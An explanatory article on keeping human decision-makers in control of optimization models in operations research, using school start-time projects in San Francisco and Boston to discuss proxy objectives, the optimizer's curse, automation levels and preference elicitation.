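# Keeping human decision-makers in control of AI-assisted operations research

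## Optimization models and the people who decide with them

Operations research (OR) uses mathematical models to recommend decisions in organizations, such as which warehouse should supply which shop, how many nurses a ward needs on Sunday night, or what a seat on tomorrow's flight should cost. According to *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001), it began in Britain in the late 1930s, as the country prepared for war, and spread to the United States and then to business and government. Language models, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT, can now write such a model from a description in plain words, run it, explain the answer and revise it on request. A person is still accountable for the decision, and whether that person can understand and correct it depends partly on how an optimization model works.

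### Ten schools and three start times

*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) simplifies a real problem of the San Francisco public schools into an example small enough to write out in full. Ten schools, with 5,857 students who rely on district transport, now start at six different times between 8:00 and 9:30. The district wants only three start times: 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. With three choices for each school, there are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, possible timetables, far too many to check by hand.

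An optimization model of this problem consists of decision variables, constraints and an objective function. The decision variables stand for what someone has to choose, here a start time for each school. Constraints are conditions that every allowed decision must meet, and this model has only one of substance: each school gets exactly one start time. The objective function is a formula that gives every timetable a score. In this case the lowest score is best. A solver is the program that computes the best allowed decision, or one close to it. Drossman and colleagues write the problem as

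$$\min_{x,\,c,\,\ell}\;\; \alpha\,\ell \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} c_q \;-\; \sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{t\in T}\gamma_{q,t}\,x_{q,t}$$

subject to

$$\sum_{t\in T} x_{q,t}=1,\qquad c_q\ge \sum_{t\in T} h_t x_{q,t}-o_q,\qquad c_q\ge o_q-\sum_{t\in T} h_t x_{q,t}\qquad \text{for every school } q,$$

$$\ell\ge\sum_{q\in Q} e_q x_{q,t}\quad \text{for every start time } t,\qquad x_{q,t}\in\{0,1\}.$$

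| Symbol | Meaning | Where its value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$, $T$ | the ten schools; the three start times | the district |
| $x_{q,t}$ | 1 if school $q$ starts at time $t$, otherwise 0 | the solver |
| $h_t$, $o_q$ | clock time of option $t$; present start of school $q$ | the district |
| $e_q$ | number of students at school $q$ | the district |
| $c_q$ | minutes by which school $q$'s start changes, earlier or later | follows from $x$ |
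| $\ell$ | peak load: students in the fullest time slot | follows from $x$ |
| $\alpha$, $\beta$ | weight of the peak load; weight of the average change | the decision-maker |
| $\gamma_{q,t}$ | how much the decision-maker likes school $q$ to start at $t$ | the decision-maker |

The peak load is a proxy for transport cost, because a district that brings many students to school at once needs more buses. The average change is a proxy for disruption to families and staff. Wishes about individual schools have a minus sign, so fulfilling one lowers the score.

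An absolute value and a maximum are awkward for a solver, so the model replaces them with inequalities that require $c_q$ to be at least the change in either direction and $\ell$ to be at least the load of each slot. Minimizing the score then pushes both down until they equal the true change and the true peak. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, built from sums of variables times fixed numbers, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Solvers for such programs avoid checking every timetable individually by splitting the set into groups. They compute a limit on how good any timetable in a group could be, and drop the group if a timetable already found is better than that limit.

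In the base timetable that Drossman and colleagues start from, no school could move to a slot closer to its present start time. The fullest slot, 7:50, has 2,565 students, and start times change by an average of 8.5 minutes. Everett Middle School, which has 709 students, starts at 8:00 today and at 7:50 in this timetable. Moving it to 8:40 lowers the peak only to 2,537, because 8:40 then becomes the fullest slot, and raises the average change to 11.5 minutes. Moving it to 9:30 lowers the peak to 2,173 but raises the average change to 16.5 minutes. Suppose a timetable receives one penalty point per hundred students at the peak and one per minute of average change. The 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30 versions then score 34.15, 36.87 and 38.23, so Everett stays at 7:50. A transport manager who assigns three points per hundred students would prefer the 9:30 version. A principal who keeps the original penalties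 but subtracts three points for an 8:40 start at Everett would narrowly prefer the 8:40 version. The enrolments and solver are the same in all three cases, but the weights differ, and a solver cannot supply them.

The modeller is the specialist who builds the model, and the decision-maker is the person with authority to accept, change or reject what the solver recommends, in this case someone at the head of the district. Students, families and teachers live with the result and mostly lack that authority. Drossman and colleagues use "decision-maker" more loosely, for anyone who consults the software, including parents and principals. This causes no problem in their example, where each user has a private set of weights. But a real district gets one timetable, so someone has to decide whose $\gamma$ goes into the formula. San Francisco gave principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators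 interactive tools to explore the trade-offs, after an earlier attempt in Boston had failed because people there felt excluded.

### Where the formula comes from

To write a formula like the school one, a modeller has to get the information from people who do not think in weights. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 modellers in the United States about how they do this for *It Was a Magical Box*. The modellers worked in manufacturing, logistics, healthcare, defence, education and several other fields. In interviews of about 44 minutes, each recalled one or two real projects and drew a diagram of the work while describing it. The researchers identified six stages from the transcripts: finding out what the problem is, preparing the data, formulating the model, writing it as code, checking it, and putting it into use. The modellers described constant backtracking between these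 stages.

First requests were vague and sometimes contradictory. A modeller in defence called them "never specific enough from a modeling perspective". One in transportation said that 99 percent of the time the customer would find something missing from the model, usually something nobody had mentioned. This is partly because the knowledge is spread among different people, such as managers, engineers and the staff who will use the plan, and their accounts conflict. It is also partly because people notice a requirement when they see it broken. A modeller in education found that the best way to get people to look at a plan critically was to show them a draft. A consultant said that clients sometimes ask for optimization when they need to change how they work.

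Data work took up much of the effort, 70 percent by some estimates, and the available data determined what a model could include. Computing time also forced compromises. One team's first model ran for more than 24 hours, so the team split the problem into smaller stages and used rules of thumb for parts of it. Because of such compromises, the "optimal" plan a decision-maker receives is often a good plan for a simplified version of the problem.

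Lawless and colleagues consider dialogue with the people concerned as important to a project's success as data and decisions. The modeller in defence said that without it the project "would have never really gotten off the ground". Another warned that people who feel left behind "have zero trust in the model". Dialogue is also slow, which explains much of the interest in language models that could take over part of it. The consultant was uneasy about this because someone without training could get a wrong answer and not know it.

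Fifteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Six of the modellers were doctoral students, six were recruited through personal contacts, and the study includes only the modellers' accounts of conversations that their clients might remember differently. But modellers in healthcare, logistics and education all complained about vague requests. Their complaints fit the school example, where a parent says that mornings are hard and somebody must turn that into a number.

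### Where the person stands

Once a model exists, its answer can take effect with more or less human involvement. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied this for remotely operated undersea vehicles, where an operator shares control with a computer. Their ten levels of automation run from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. Applied to the school district, the scale gives four positions that a person can hold:

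| Position of the person | Levels | In the school district |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing with advice | 2–4: the computer offers all the options, a few, or one | A planner compares timetables and picks one, or draws up another |
| Approving | 5: the computer acts if the person approves | The timetable takes effect when the superintendent signs it |
| Supervising with a veto | 6: the computer acts unless the person stops it in time | The timetable takes effect on Friday unless the superintendent objects |
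| Absent from the decision | 7–10: the computer acts, and informs the person always, on request, at its own discretion, or never | New start times go straight to the schools and the bus company |

Approving and supervising with a veto are adjacent on the scale, but they differ when the person does nothing. If the superintendent is ill for a week, a timetable that needs a signature waits, while one with a deadline for objections takes effect. A veto's value also depends on the time allowed for it. Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes US Army operators of Patriot missiles during the war in Iraq who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Their displays were confusing and they had too little training. The missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

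In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They give each function its own level of automation, because a single number for the whole system would hide the differences between them. A district could automatically collect enrolments and compute peak loads, leave the choice of timetable to a planner, and then automatically send the chosen times to the bus company. They also stress that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A planner who used to draw up timetables and now checks them has a different job, and perhaps fewer chances to learn what makes a timetable bad.

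The scale is more useful as a vocabulary than as a guide to how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that their predictions often fail to match observation.

OR has at least some practical experience to draw on. Little (2004), in *Comments on "Models and Managers"*, quotes an email from Marshall Fisher, a researcher who had also built models for delivery routes and shop stock. Some of Fisher's models ran overnight without human intervention and scheduled the next day's deliveries. They had to be very accurate, but once validated they could run as black boxes. Others supported a manager who stayed in charge, and for these Fisher found that "simplicity and transparency beats complex optimization every time". Most of his failures came from giving managers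 a sophisticated model whose recommendations they did not understand and would not carry out. He also saw some managers tire of maintaining a simple model and later switch to an automatic one.

### Little and Ackoff on models and managers

John Little, who built marketing models at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made much the same complaint decades before. Little (1970), in *Models and Managers*, observed that managers practically never used the field's models, and set six requirements for one that they would use. It should be: simple to understand; robust, so that it is hard to get absurd answers from it; easy to control; adaptive, so that new information can change it; complete on important matters, even where only someone's judgement can put a number on them; and easy to communicate with. By easy to control, Little meant that users know what to put in to get a given answer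 out. Little later explained this as transparency, meaning that managers should know what happens when they change an input, though the original definition could also describe a model that users steer to the answer they want. The evidence on judgemental estimates was mixed. Two field experiments and a laboratory study found that models using them led to better decisions, while two sets of laboratory experiments by Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin found worse decisions on average. Ackoff (1979), in *The Future of Operational Research is Past*, went further and attacked the field's idea of optimization and its pursuit of objectivity. By Pidd's account, Ackoff accepted mathematical models for tasks such as scheduling, but held that managers mostly face "messes", ill-defined situations in which many people want conflicting things, and that planners should plan with those people instead of for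 them. Two decades later, Pidd thought Ackoff was right about messes but wrong to dismiss large mathematical models in strategy, where airlines and others had come to rely on them for pricing.

Making a school timetable is an ordinary scheduling problem as a calculation, but it becomes a mess when ten groups of parents are involved.

### What human alignment means

In operations research, human alignment is how closely what a system optimizes matches what the people it serves want. The term is new to the field and still loosely defined. *Making a Case for Research Collaboration Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (Kulkarni, Brero and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 workshop where one panel on human alignment covered objectives, stakeholders' preferences, explanations and trust. These topics are connected but raise three separate questions about any system that recommends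 decisions.

The objective may be wrong. The school formula counts students, but the district pays for buses. If two small schools at opposite ends of the city need as many buses as one large school, the timetable with the lowest peak in student numbers may save no money. The formula's weights may also reflect the wrong person's priorities.

A superintendent who receives ten start times and two totals can judge the result only in part. The superintendent can see that Everett starts earlier than before, but not which weights produced the timetable or whether one of the other 59,048 possible timetables would have suited the district better.

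A superintendent who can only approve or reject a timetable has no way to improve it. Improving it requires someone who can set a school's start time, change a weight or add a constraint, and then rerun the solver before the district signs its bus contracts.

A system can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. A superintendent who can change a timetable but can't judge it may replace it with a worse one. A clear explanation is of little use to a principal who sees what is wrong with the timetable but has no say in it. When nobody reviews the result before it takes effect, as with Fisher's overnight delivery routes, the objective and constraints have to be right before the model runs.

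## How an objective can differ from what people want

A solver can find the exact optimum of the school model and still produce a timetable that people don't want. The transport office may have chosen an objective that saves it money but makes things worse for the schools. Peak load may poorly predict the number of buses needed. The objective may leave out something that matters to families, such as siblings at different schools. Or some of its numbers may be slightly wrong, in which case the solver tends to choose a timetable that the errors make look better than it is. A faster solver fixes none of these problems, and each needs a different remedy.

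### A good answer for one department

Charles Hitch was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953), he complained that analysts often settled for "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". He thought that calculating with the wrong criterion amounted to answering the wrong question. McKean's lecture *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953) elaborates on Hitch's paper and defines suboptimization as a choice among a narrow range of options by some level of an organization below the top.

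Suboptimization is unavoidable because nobody can compare every possible use of a large organization's money at once. It does harm when a lower level of the organization ignores costs and gains that fall elsewhere. One of McKean's examples is a manufacturer that delivers machine parts to customers. Rail delivery would cost the delivery department $100,000 a year and a fleet of trucks $110,000, but the trucks would save the production department $30,000 by letting it build plants in cheaper places. A delivery department that minimizes its own costs picks rail, and the firm is $20,000 worse off. McKean compares such a department to a factory that burns soft coal and raises its neighbours' laundry bills.

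One remedy is to charge each department for what it uses. McKean thought that soldiers who bought their clothes out of an allowance would look after them, but he doubted that an allowance would work as well for rifles and hand grenades.

### Measures that stand in for goals

Even the head of a firm cannot simply put profit into a formula, because profit depends on future events and on how much risk the firm will accept. Analysts instead use what McKean calls a proximate criterion, such as the cost of delivering within 48 hours. Several such criteria are usually available, and they can lead to different choices. In 1950 RAND finished a study of the Air Force's next bomber that covered some 400,000 combinations of bombs and aircraft. CSBA's *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, a defence think tank's history of such studies, lists the three ratios that the study maximized: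 damage for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per crew lost. The cost and weight ratios were highest for a propeller-driven aircraft of about 107,000 pounds, while the crew ratio was highest for one of about 170,000. The Air Force rejected the advice, which would have meant giving up jet bombers.

Ratios also hide scale. In a later example of McKean's, one bombing system destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another destroys 200 for $50 billion. The cheaper system destroys more targets per dollar, although it "might merely invite and lose a war inexpensively".

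The peak load in the school model is also an imperfect stand-in for the number of buses a district needs. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) simulated ways of assigning schools to three start times in an artificial district. Spreading the bus routes evenly over the three times, which is the aim of minimizing the peak load, required 151 buses. Choosing the times so that a bus leaving one school could easily reach the next required 136, or 15 fewer.

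### What happens to whatever the formula omits

*Working Anything but 9 to 5*, a *New York Times* article (Kantor, 2014), describes Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old single mother who made coffee at a Starbucks in San Diego. Navarro rarely learned her shifts more than three days before the week began, and with each new schedule she had to find someone to look after her son. She had put her degree on hold because she could not commit to classes, and she feared that asking for steadier hours would get her fewer of them. According to Salon (2014), the company's software planned hours from sales patterns. It could match staff to customers, but Navarro, not Starbucks, had to arrange child care at short notice.

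Starbucks quickly promised to post hours a week ahead and make the software more flexible (Hill, 2014, *Starbucks brews changes to its scheduling algorithm*). It also promised to address shifts in which the same person closes a shop late at night and opens it the next morning, according to RetailWire's *Starbucks moderates ‘clopening’ practices*. But Fast Casual's *Single mom's scheduling woes prompt Starbucks to reassess policies, procedures* (2014) notes that Kantor's article also pointed to pressure on managers to keep staffing costs low, and a manager under that pressure could write the same shifts by hand. A year later, a survey of Starbucks workers, Center for Popular Democracy's *The Grind* (2015), found that the company was not keeping its promises and that labour costs still came first. The Center campaigns on scheduling, so it is not neutral, but its finding is what one would expect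 if Starbucks adjusted the software and left managers' budgets unchanged.

An optimizer can produce erratic shifts even if nobody wants them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why with a mathematical model. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute because increasing any of them uses up some of a shared budget. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The system receives a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others, and it maximizes this proxy.

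If the process settles at some state, every ignored attribute is at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, which the system could use to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path, with starting values chosen for easy arithmetic. No value can fall below zero.

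| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises and then falls, so the system would have pleased anyone who judged it by its early results. Giving up a tenth of a point of diversity adds more than half a point of revenue at the start, but only about a hundredth of a point at the "later" stage.

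With lower floors the loss can be far larger. The main theorem concerns the set

$$\{\,s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and }\ U(s)\ge u\,\}.$$

Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every number $u$. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then, for any level of utility, optimizing the proxy ends below that level if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

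A practitioner can reject several of the theorem's assumptions. Not everything competes for one budget. For example, running fewer buses saves money and also cuts exhaust fumes. Labour law, opening hours and physical limits often keep the floors high by ruling out the worst states. Organizations also revise their objectives, whereas the proxy in the theorem stays fixed. The assumption of relentless optimization is harder to dismiss in OR, because a solver that returns an optimum has pushed the objective as far as its constraints allow.

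Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also derive two remedies. The first is for the system to hold every attribute the proxy ignores at its present level. Any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but someone has to know which attributes to hold. The second is to keep changing the proxy. The person chooses the attributes that currently add most to utility for the resources they use, lets the system run briefly, and then chooses again. This is guaranteed to help only if the system wastes no resources and moves slowly relative to how fast the person can react. A solver goes straight to its optimum, so a planner who wanted this protection would have to limit how much each plan may differ from the last.

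### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Errors in the data can mislead even when the objective is exactly right and the errors cancel out on average. Suppose a firm compares ten delivery plans, each truly worth 100, and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the chosen plan's estimate averages about 115, although the plan is worth 100. With a hundred plans the highest estimate averages about 125, and with a thousand it averages about 132. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

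The plans need not be equally good for this to happen. Write $v_i$ for the true value of plan $i$ and $V_i$ for its estimate, which is right on average. Let $i^*$ be the plan with the highest estimate and $j$ the plan that is truly best. Then

$$E[V_{i^*}]\;\ge\;E[V_j]\;=\;v_j\;\ge\;E[v_{i^*}].$$

The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best plan, and no chosen plan can be worth more than the best one. So the chosen plan's estimated value is, on average, at least as high as its true value. In corrected simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. A plan that is much better than the rest usually wins even without an error in its favor.

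The same effect can occur when a solver searches thousands of timetables. If someone has underestimated the driving time between two schools, timetables that include that trip look better than they are, and the solver may choose one of them. Because many timetables share the same errors, though, the effect is smaller than it would be with thousands of independent estimates.

The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average before believing it, which statisticians call shrinkage. Assume that the true values of plans are themselves normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and that the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the expected true value of a plan with estimate $V_i$ is

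$$E[v_i\mid V_i]=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V_i-\mu).$$

In the example all ten plans are equal, so $\tau$ and the fraction are both zero, and the estimate of 115 shrinks to 100. If the plans really differ, with $\tau$ also equal to 10, the winning estimate averages about 122. The fraction is then one half and the corrected figure is about 111, which is what the chosen plan is worth on average. Nobody knows $\tau$ in advance, but the estimates contain evidence about it. If they vary no more than the errors alone would cause, the plans probably differ little.

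When all estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage corrects the predicted value of the chosen option without changing which option is chosen. When reliability differs, shrinkage can also change the choice. For example, suppose the options' true values have a mean of $\mu=100$ and a standard deviation of $\tau=10$. An estimate of 125 with a standard error of 20 shrinks to 105, while an estimate of 120 with a standard error of 5 shrinks only to 116, so the second option becomes the better choice.

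Smith and Winkler call this "disciplined skepticism", and suggest that the optimizer's curse may be one reason decision-makers distrust analyses. A manager whose projects keep falling short of their forecasts is right to discount the next forecast. But shrinkage removes only the effect of noise, and peak load, for example, can be the wrong thing to minimize even when the estimate of it is perfectly accurate.

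### Boston's school timetable of 2017

Boston's start times dated from 1990, when the city sorted its schools into groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The schools were supposed to rotate through these times every five years, but the city never enforced the rule. By 2017 elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods started later, and high schools often started too early for teenagers to get enough sleep. That year Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won a competition to redesign the bus routes. They report that their routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes staff had planned by hand. The district cautiously removed 50 buses in the first year and saved almost $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

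The team then optimized school start times. The district wanted later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for elementary schools so that children would get home before dark, support for children with special needs, lower costs, and a fairer distribution of good start times. In December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved the reform, and the district published new times for 105 of its 125 schools.

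The plan did well by the district's own measures. Law professor Ellen Goodman gives the figures in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Before the reform, white students were the only group whose most common start time was between 8:00 and 9:00, the most desirable slot, and only 39 percent of them had it. Under the plan, about 54 percent of students in every major racial and ethnic group would have had it. The district stood to save up to $15 million. School officials said they would put the savings back into classrooms, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017).

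Many families stood to lose a great deal. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and parents with children at different schools would have faced as many as three bus schedules. Earlier finishes would have meant paying for after-school care, and later ones would have interfered with teenagers' jobs. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and parents came to a School Committee meeting with signs that read "Families over algorithms". The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and a lawyers' civil-rights group also opposed the plan, because poorer households have less flexibility to adjust. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times, but the district kept the bus routes. Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) quotes a letter in which Chang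 explained that the new times disrupted family schedules more than the district had intended.

Chang's explanation suggests the objective was wrong. A solver will move 84 percent of schools, some by two hours or more, if large changes carry too small a penalty. The San Francisco formula includes a term for such changes, the average change in start time. Goodman thinks a rerun with more weight on stability might have won more support, though with some loss of equity.

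Members of the MIT team later put more blame on the process. Drossman and colleagues, who include Martin, trace the failure to this feeling of exclusion. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the study of the later San Francisco project, says that earlier attempts failed on policy despite state-of-the-art optimization. The district had held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people, but the consultations did not make clear what would happen to each family's schedule, and families could not try out alternatives. Joichi Ito, a professor at MIT, believed that people who understood what the algorithm was optimizing would have agreed that the new schedule was better overall.

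The people who built an algorithm have an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame it. Ito's prediction also fits poorly with the objections of civil-rights groups, which were about the plan's effects. Yet the district could hardly have found the right weight for disruption without a better process. It had surveyed parents about start times, and the team found that they disagreed widely, even within a single school. But a parent's favourite start time does not show how much a two-hour change would hurt. Many parents could only judge that once they saw a draft for their own school, and by then the draft was already a decision, due to take effect nine months later. The objective was probably at fault, and the process explains why nobody found out in time. Even a better process might not have saved this plan, because some families would have been worse off under it however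 well the district explained it.

### Would more constraints help?

After a plan causes harm, planners can add a constraint that forbids it, such as a 45-minute limit on changes to any school's start time or a week's notice for every barista. These constraints prevent only harms that planners already know about, and people notice some requirements only when a plan breaks them.

A constraint also treats every permitted outcome as equally good. If the limit is 45 minutes and smaller changes carry no penalty, a solver will move a school's start time by 44 minutes for a trivial saving. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, such a limit raises the minimum level of an ignored attribute, but the attribute still ends up at that minimum. Planners should therefore set limits at levels that people could accept every day. The cheapest plan often only just meets a limit on riding time, so if the estimated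 driving times are a little short, the real ride will exceed the limit.

If there are enough constraints, no plan may satisfy all of them. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a paper on redrawing San Francisco's school zones, reports that imposing the ideal constraints often makes the problem infeasible. Someone then has to decide which constraints to relax, and the people affected may disagree, so the district again has to weigh one group's wishes against another's.

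The strictest policy would be to keep everything that the formula omits unchanged. Boston's new bus routes came close to this. They left school start times alone and did not lengthen rides, and that part of the project survived. But Bertsimas and colleagues could have reduced the fleet to 450 buses if they had been free to change the start times.

### Whose goals count

The omitted-attributes theorem assumes one person with one utility function, but a school district has thousands of people, each with their own preferences. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats combining several people's preferences as an alignment problem in itself. Suppose a new timetable would save 100 families ten minutes each morning but make ten other families lose an hour. A rule that compares total minutes would accept the change, because it saves 1,000 and loses 600, while a rule that protects whoever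 loses most would reject it. A solver can apply either rule, but choosing between them is not a technical decision.

It also matters whose views are heard. In the MIT Media Lab's *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI*, Ito recalls that nearly all the protesters in the team's photograph were white, in a school system where white families make up about 15 percent. But parents and teachers in Mattapan and Dorchester also complained, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*. The website of QUEST, a parents' group, carried a statement that the plan would probably harm families of colour. The photograph therefore doesn't establish that a privileged minority blocked a fairer timetable. The district's survey was not a neutral measure of opinion either, because schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response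 rates.

The district measured fairness by each group's share of good start times, while the civil-rights groups asked who would find it hardest to change. The School Committee had the authority to choose between these ideas of fairness and voted unanimously for the reform, but the timetable lasted less than three weeks.

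## Finding out which trade-offs decision-makers accept

Boston's survey asked parents which start times they liked. The formula needs a different kind of answer, namely how much disruption someone would accept for a cheaper timetable. Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out which trade-offs a person accepts. If wishes about individual schools are left aside, the school model needs only one such number. Dividing the formula by the weight of the peak load gives

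$$\text{score}=\text{peak load}+r\times\text{average change},\qquad r=\beta/\alpha,$$

where $r$ is the number of students at the peak that one minute of average change is worth. One penalty point per hundred students and one per minute make $r$ equal to 100. The transport manager who tripled the penalty on students had an $r$ of 33. An analyst can ask for $r$, show people timetables and let them react, or work it out from choices they have already made.

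### Asking for weights

A rating of how important disruption is compared with transport, on a scale of 1 to 10, means little unless the person giving it knows how much of each is at stake. Most people will give a rating even without that information.

In swing weighting, the analyst asks the decision-maker to compare improvements of stated sizes. Suppose that the peak load of the available timetables runs from 2,000 to 2,600 students and the average change from 8 to 28 minutes. The analyst describes an imaginary timetable with the worst value of each and asks the superintendent which one to improve first, all the way to its best value. The superintendent chooses the average change, and the analyst gives that swing 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points the other swing, from 2,600 students down to 2,000, is worth, and the superintendent says 60. The 20-minute swing is worth 100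 points, or 5 per minute, and the 600-student swing is worth 60 points, or 0.1 per student. Reducing the average change by one minute is therefore worth as much to the superintendent as reducing the peak load by 50 students.

Now suppose the district discards every timetable with an average change above 18 minutes. This halves the swing in disruption, so a superintendent with the same values should give it 50 points instead of 100. But if the analyst wrote down only "disruption 100, transport 60" and applies those weights to the new range, a minute becomes worth 100 students, twice as many as before, even though nobody has changed their mind.

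Software that rescales every measure to run from 0 to 1 carries the same risk, because each weight then applies to whatever range the current options cover. Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) rescale measures this way in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, where a language model turns a person's written priorities into weights. Their program then shows the model the winning option in its original units, such as dollars and hours, and prompts it to revise the weights. This works best when an expert's own ranking of the options fits a weighted sum, which is not always the case.

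### Efficient plans that no weights will find

A plan is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other allowed plan is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are the measures to minimize, plan $x$ is efficient when no allowed plan $y$ has $f_k(y)\le f_k(x)$ for every $k$ and $f_k(y)<f_k(x)$ for at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of all efficient plans. Someone who cares only about these measures has no reason to choose a plan outside the frontier.

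Minimizing a weighted sum with positive weights always gives an efficient plan, but it can't reach all of them when the decisions are whole numbers. The three timetables for Everett Middle School show why, if they are treated as the only options:

| Everett starts at | Peak load | Average change (minutes) | Has the lowest score when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:50 | 2,565 | 8.5 | $r$ is above 49 |
| 8:40 | 2,537 | 11.5 | never |
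| 9:30 | 2,173 | 16.5 | $r$ is below 49 |

All three versions are efficient. The 8:40 version takes 28 students off the peak of the 7:50 version and adds three minutes, so it is preferred to the 7:50 version only if $r$ is below 9.3. It saves five minutes compared with the 9:30 version but adds 364 students to the peak, so it is preferred to that version only if $r$ is above 72.8. No value of $r$ meets both conditions, which is why the principal in the earlier example needed a bonus for Everett itself to get an 8:40 start.

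This cannot happen in a linear program, where variables can take fractional values. A linear program would also allow mixtures of the 7:50 and 9:30 versions, and one of those mixtures would have the same 11.5 minutes and a peak of at most 2,418. A school cannot start partly at 7:50 and partly at 9:30, so the frontier has a dent where that mixture would have been.

People can have good reasons to want a plan in such a dent. If the district's buses can serve at most 2,550 students in one slot, the 7:50 version is not feasible, and the 8:40 version is the least disruptive of the remaining plans. An analyst can find it by minimizing the average change subject to a limit of 2,550 on the peak. Any efficient plan solves a problem of this form for some choice of limits. In another method, decision-makers set a target for each measure, and the analyst looks for the plan whose largest miss is smallest.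 With targets of 2,540 students and 12 minutes, only the 8:40 version meets both.

Interactive multi-objective optimization uses these methods in a dialogue between a person and a solver. The solver computes one or a few efficient plans, and the person says what should improve, what may get worse and by how much. The solver turns the reply into limits or targets and computes a new plan, and the exchange continues until the person sees nothing worth changing. For example, a superintendent asks for a peak below 2,300 and gets the 9:30 version. The superintendent then notices that Everett's start has moved by 90 minutes and adds a rule the model lacked, that no school may move by more than an hour.

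The dialogue also means people don't have to review every efficient solution. Jovine and colleagues generated 4,938 efficient timetables for a university's final exams. The timetables differed on so many measures, such as how many students had two exams at once or three in a row, that almost any of them was best in some respect.

### San Francisco's spreadsheet

The San Francisco study, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* by Delarue, Lian and Martin, used this approach. California had passed a law in 2019 requiring later school starts for teenagers, and San Francisco's schools started at up to 18 different times. In December 2020 the district asked Delarue, who had worked on Boston's timetable, for help.

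According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, the researchers used a much simpler estimate of transport costs than in Boston, which cut the time to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand plans that would keep bus costs manageable and built a tool in a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked the conditions they wanted, and the tool returned the best plans that met them. By April 2021 the district had settled on three start times for its 133 schools. Many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together. The district saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport.

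Delarue and colleagues explain the success with a simple model of two teams. Only the researchers can compute a timetable, but they need officials to tell them what matters, so each team keeps waiting for the other. In the model, reducing this dependence helps more than making either team faster. Delarue and colleagues conclude that a district should invest in better interactive tools before faster algorithms, although their own tool needed a fast algorithm to be interactive.

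It is less clear how much families took part in this. Drossman and colleagues list parents and principals among the people who used the tools, but UVA Darden describes a tool for policymakers. In spring 2022, months after the change, the district surveyed elementary and K–8 families about the three start times. It said the answers would help it decide whether to adjust the times from 2024 (SFUSD, 2022). So the timetable probably reflected mostly the trade-offs that officials accepted.

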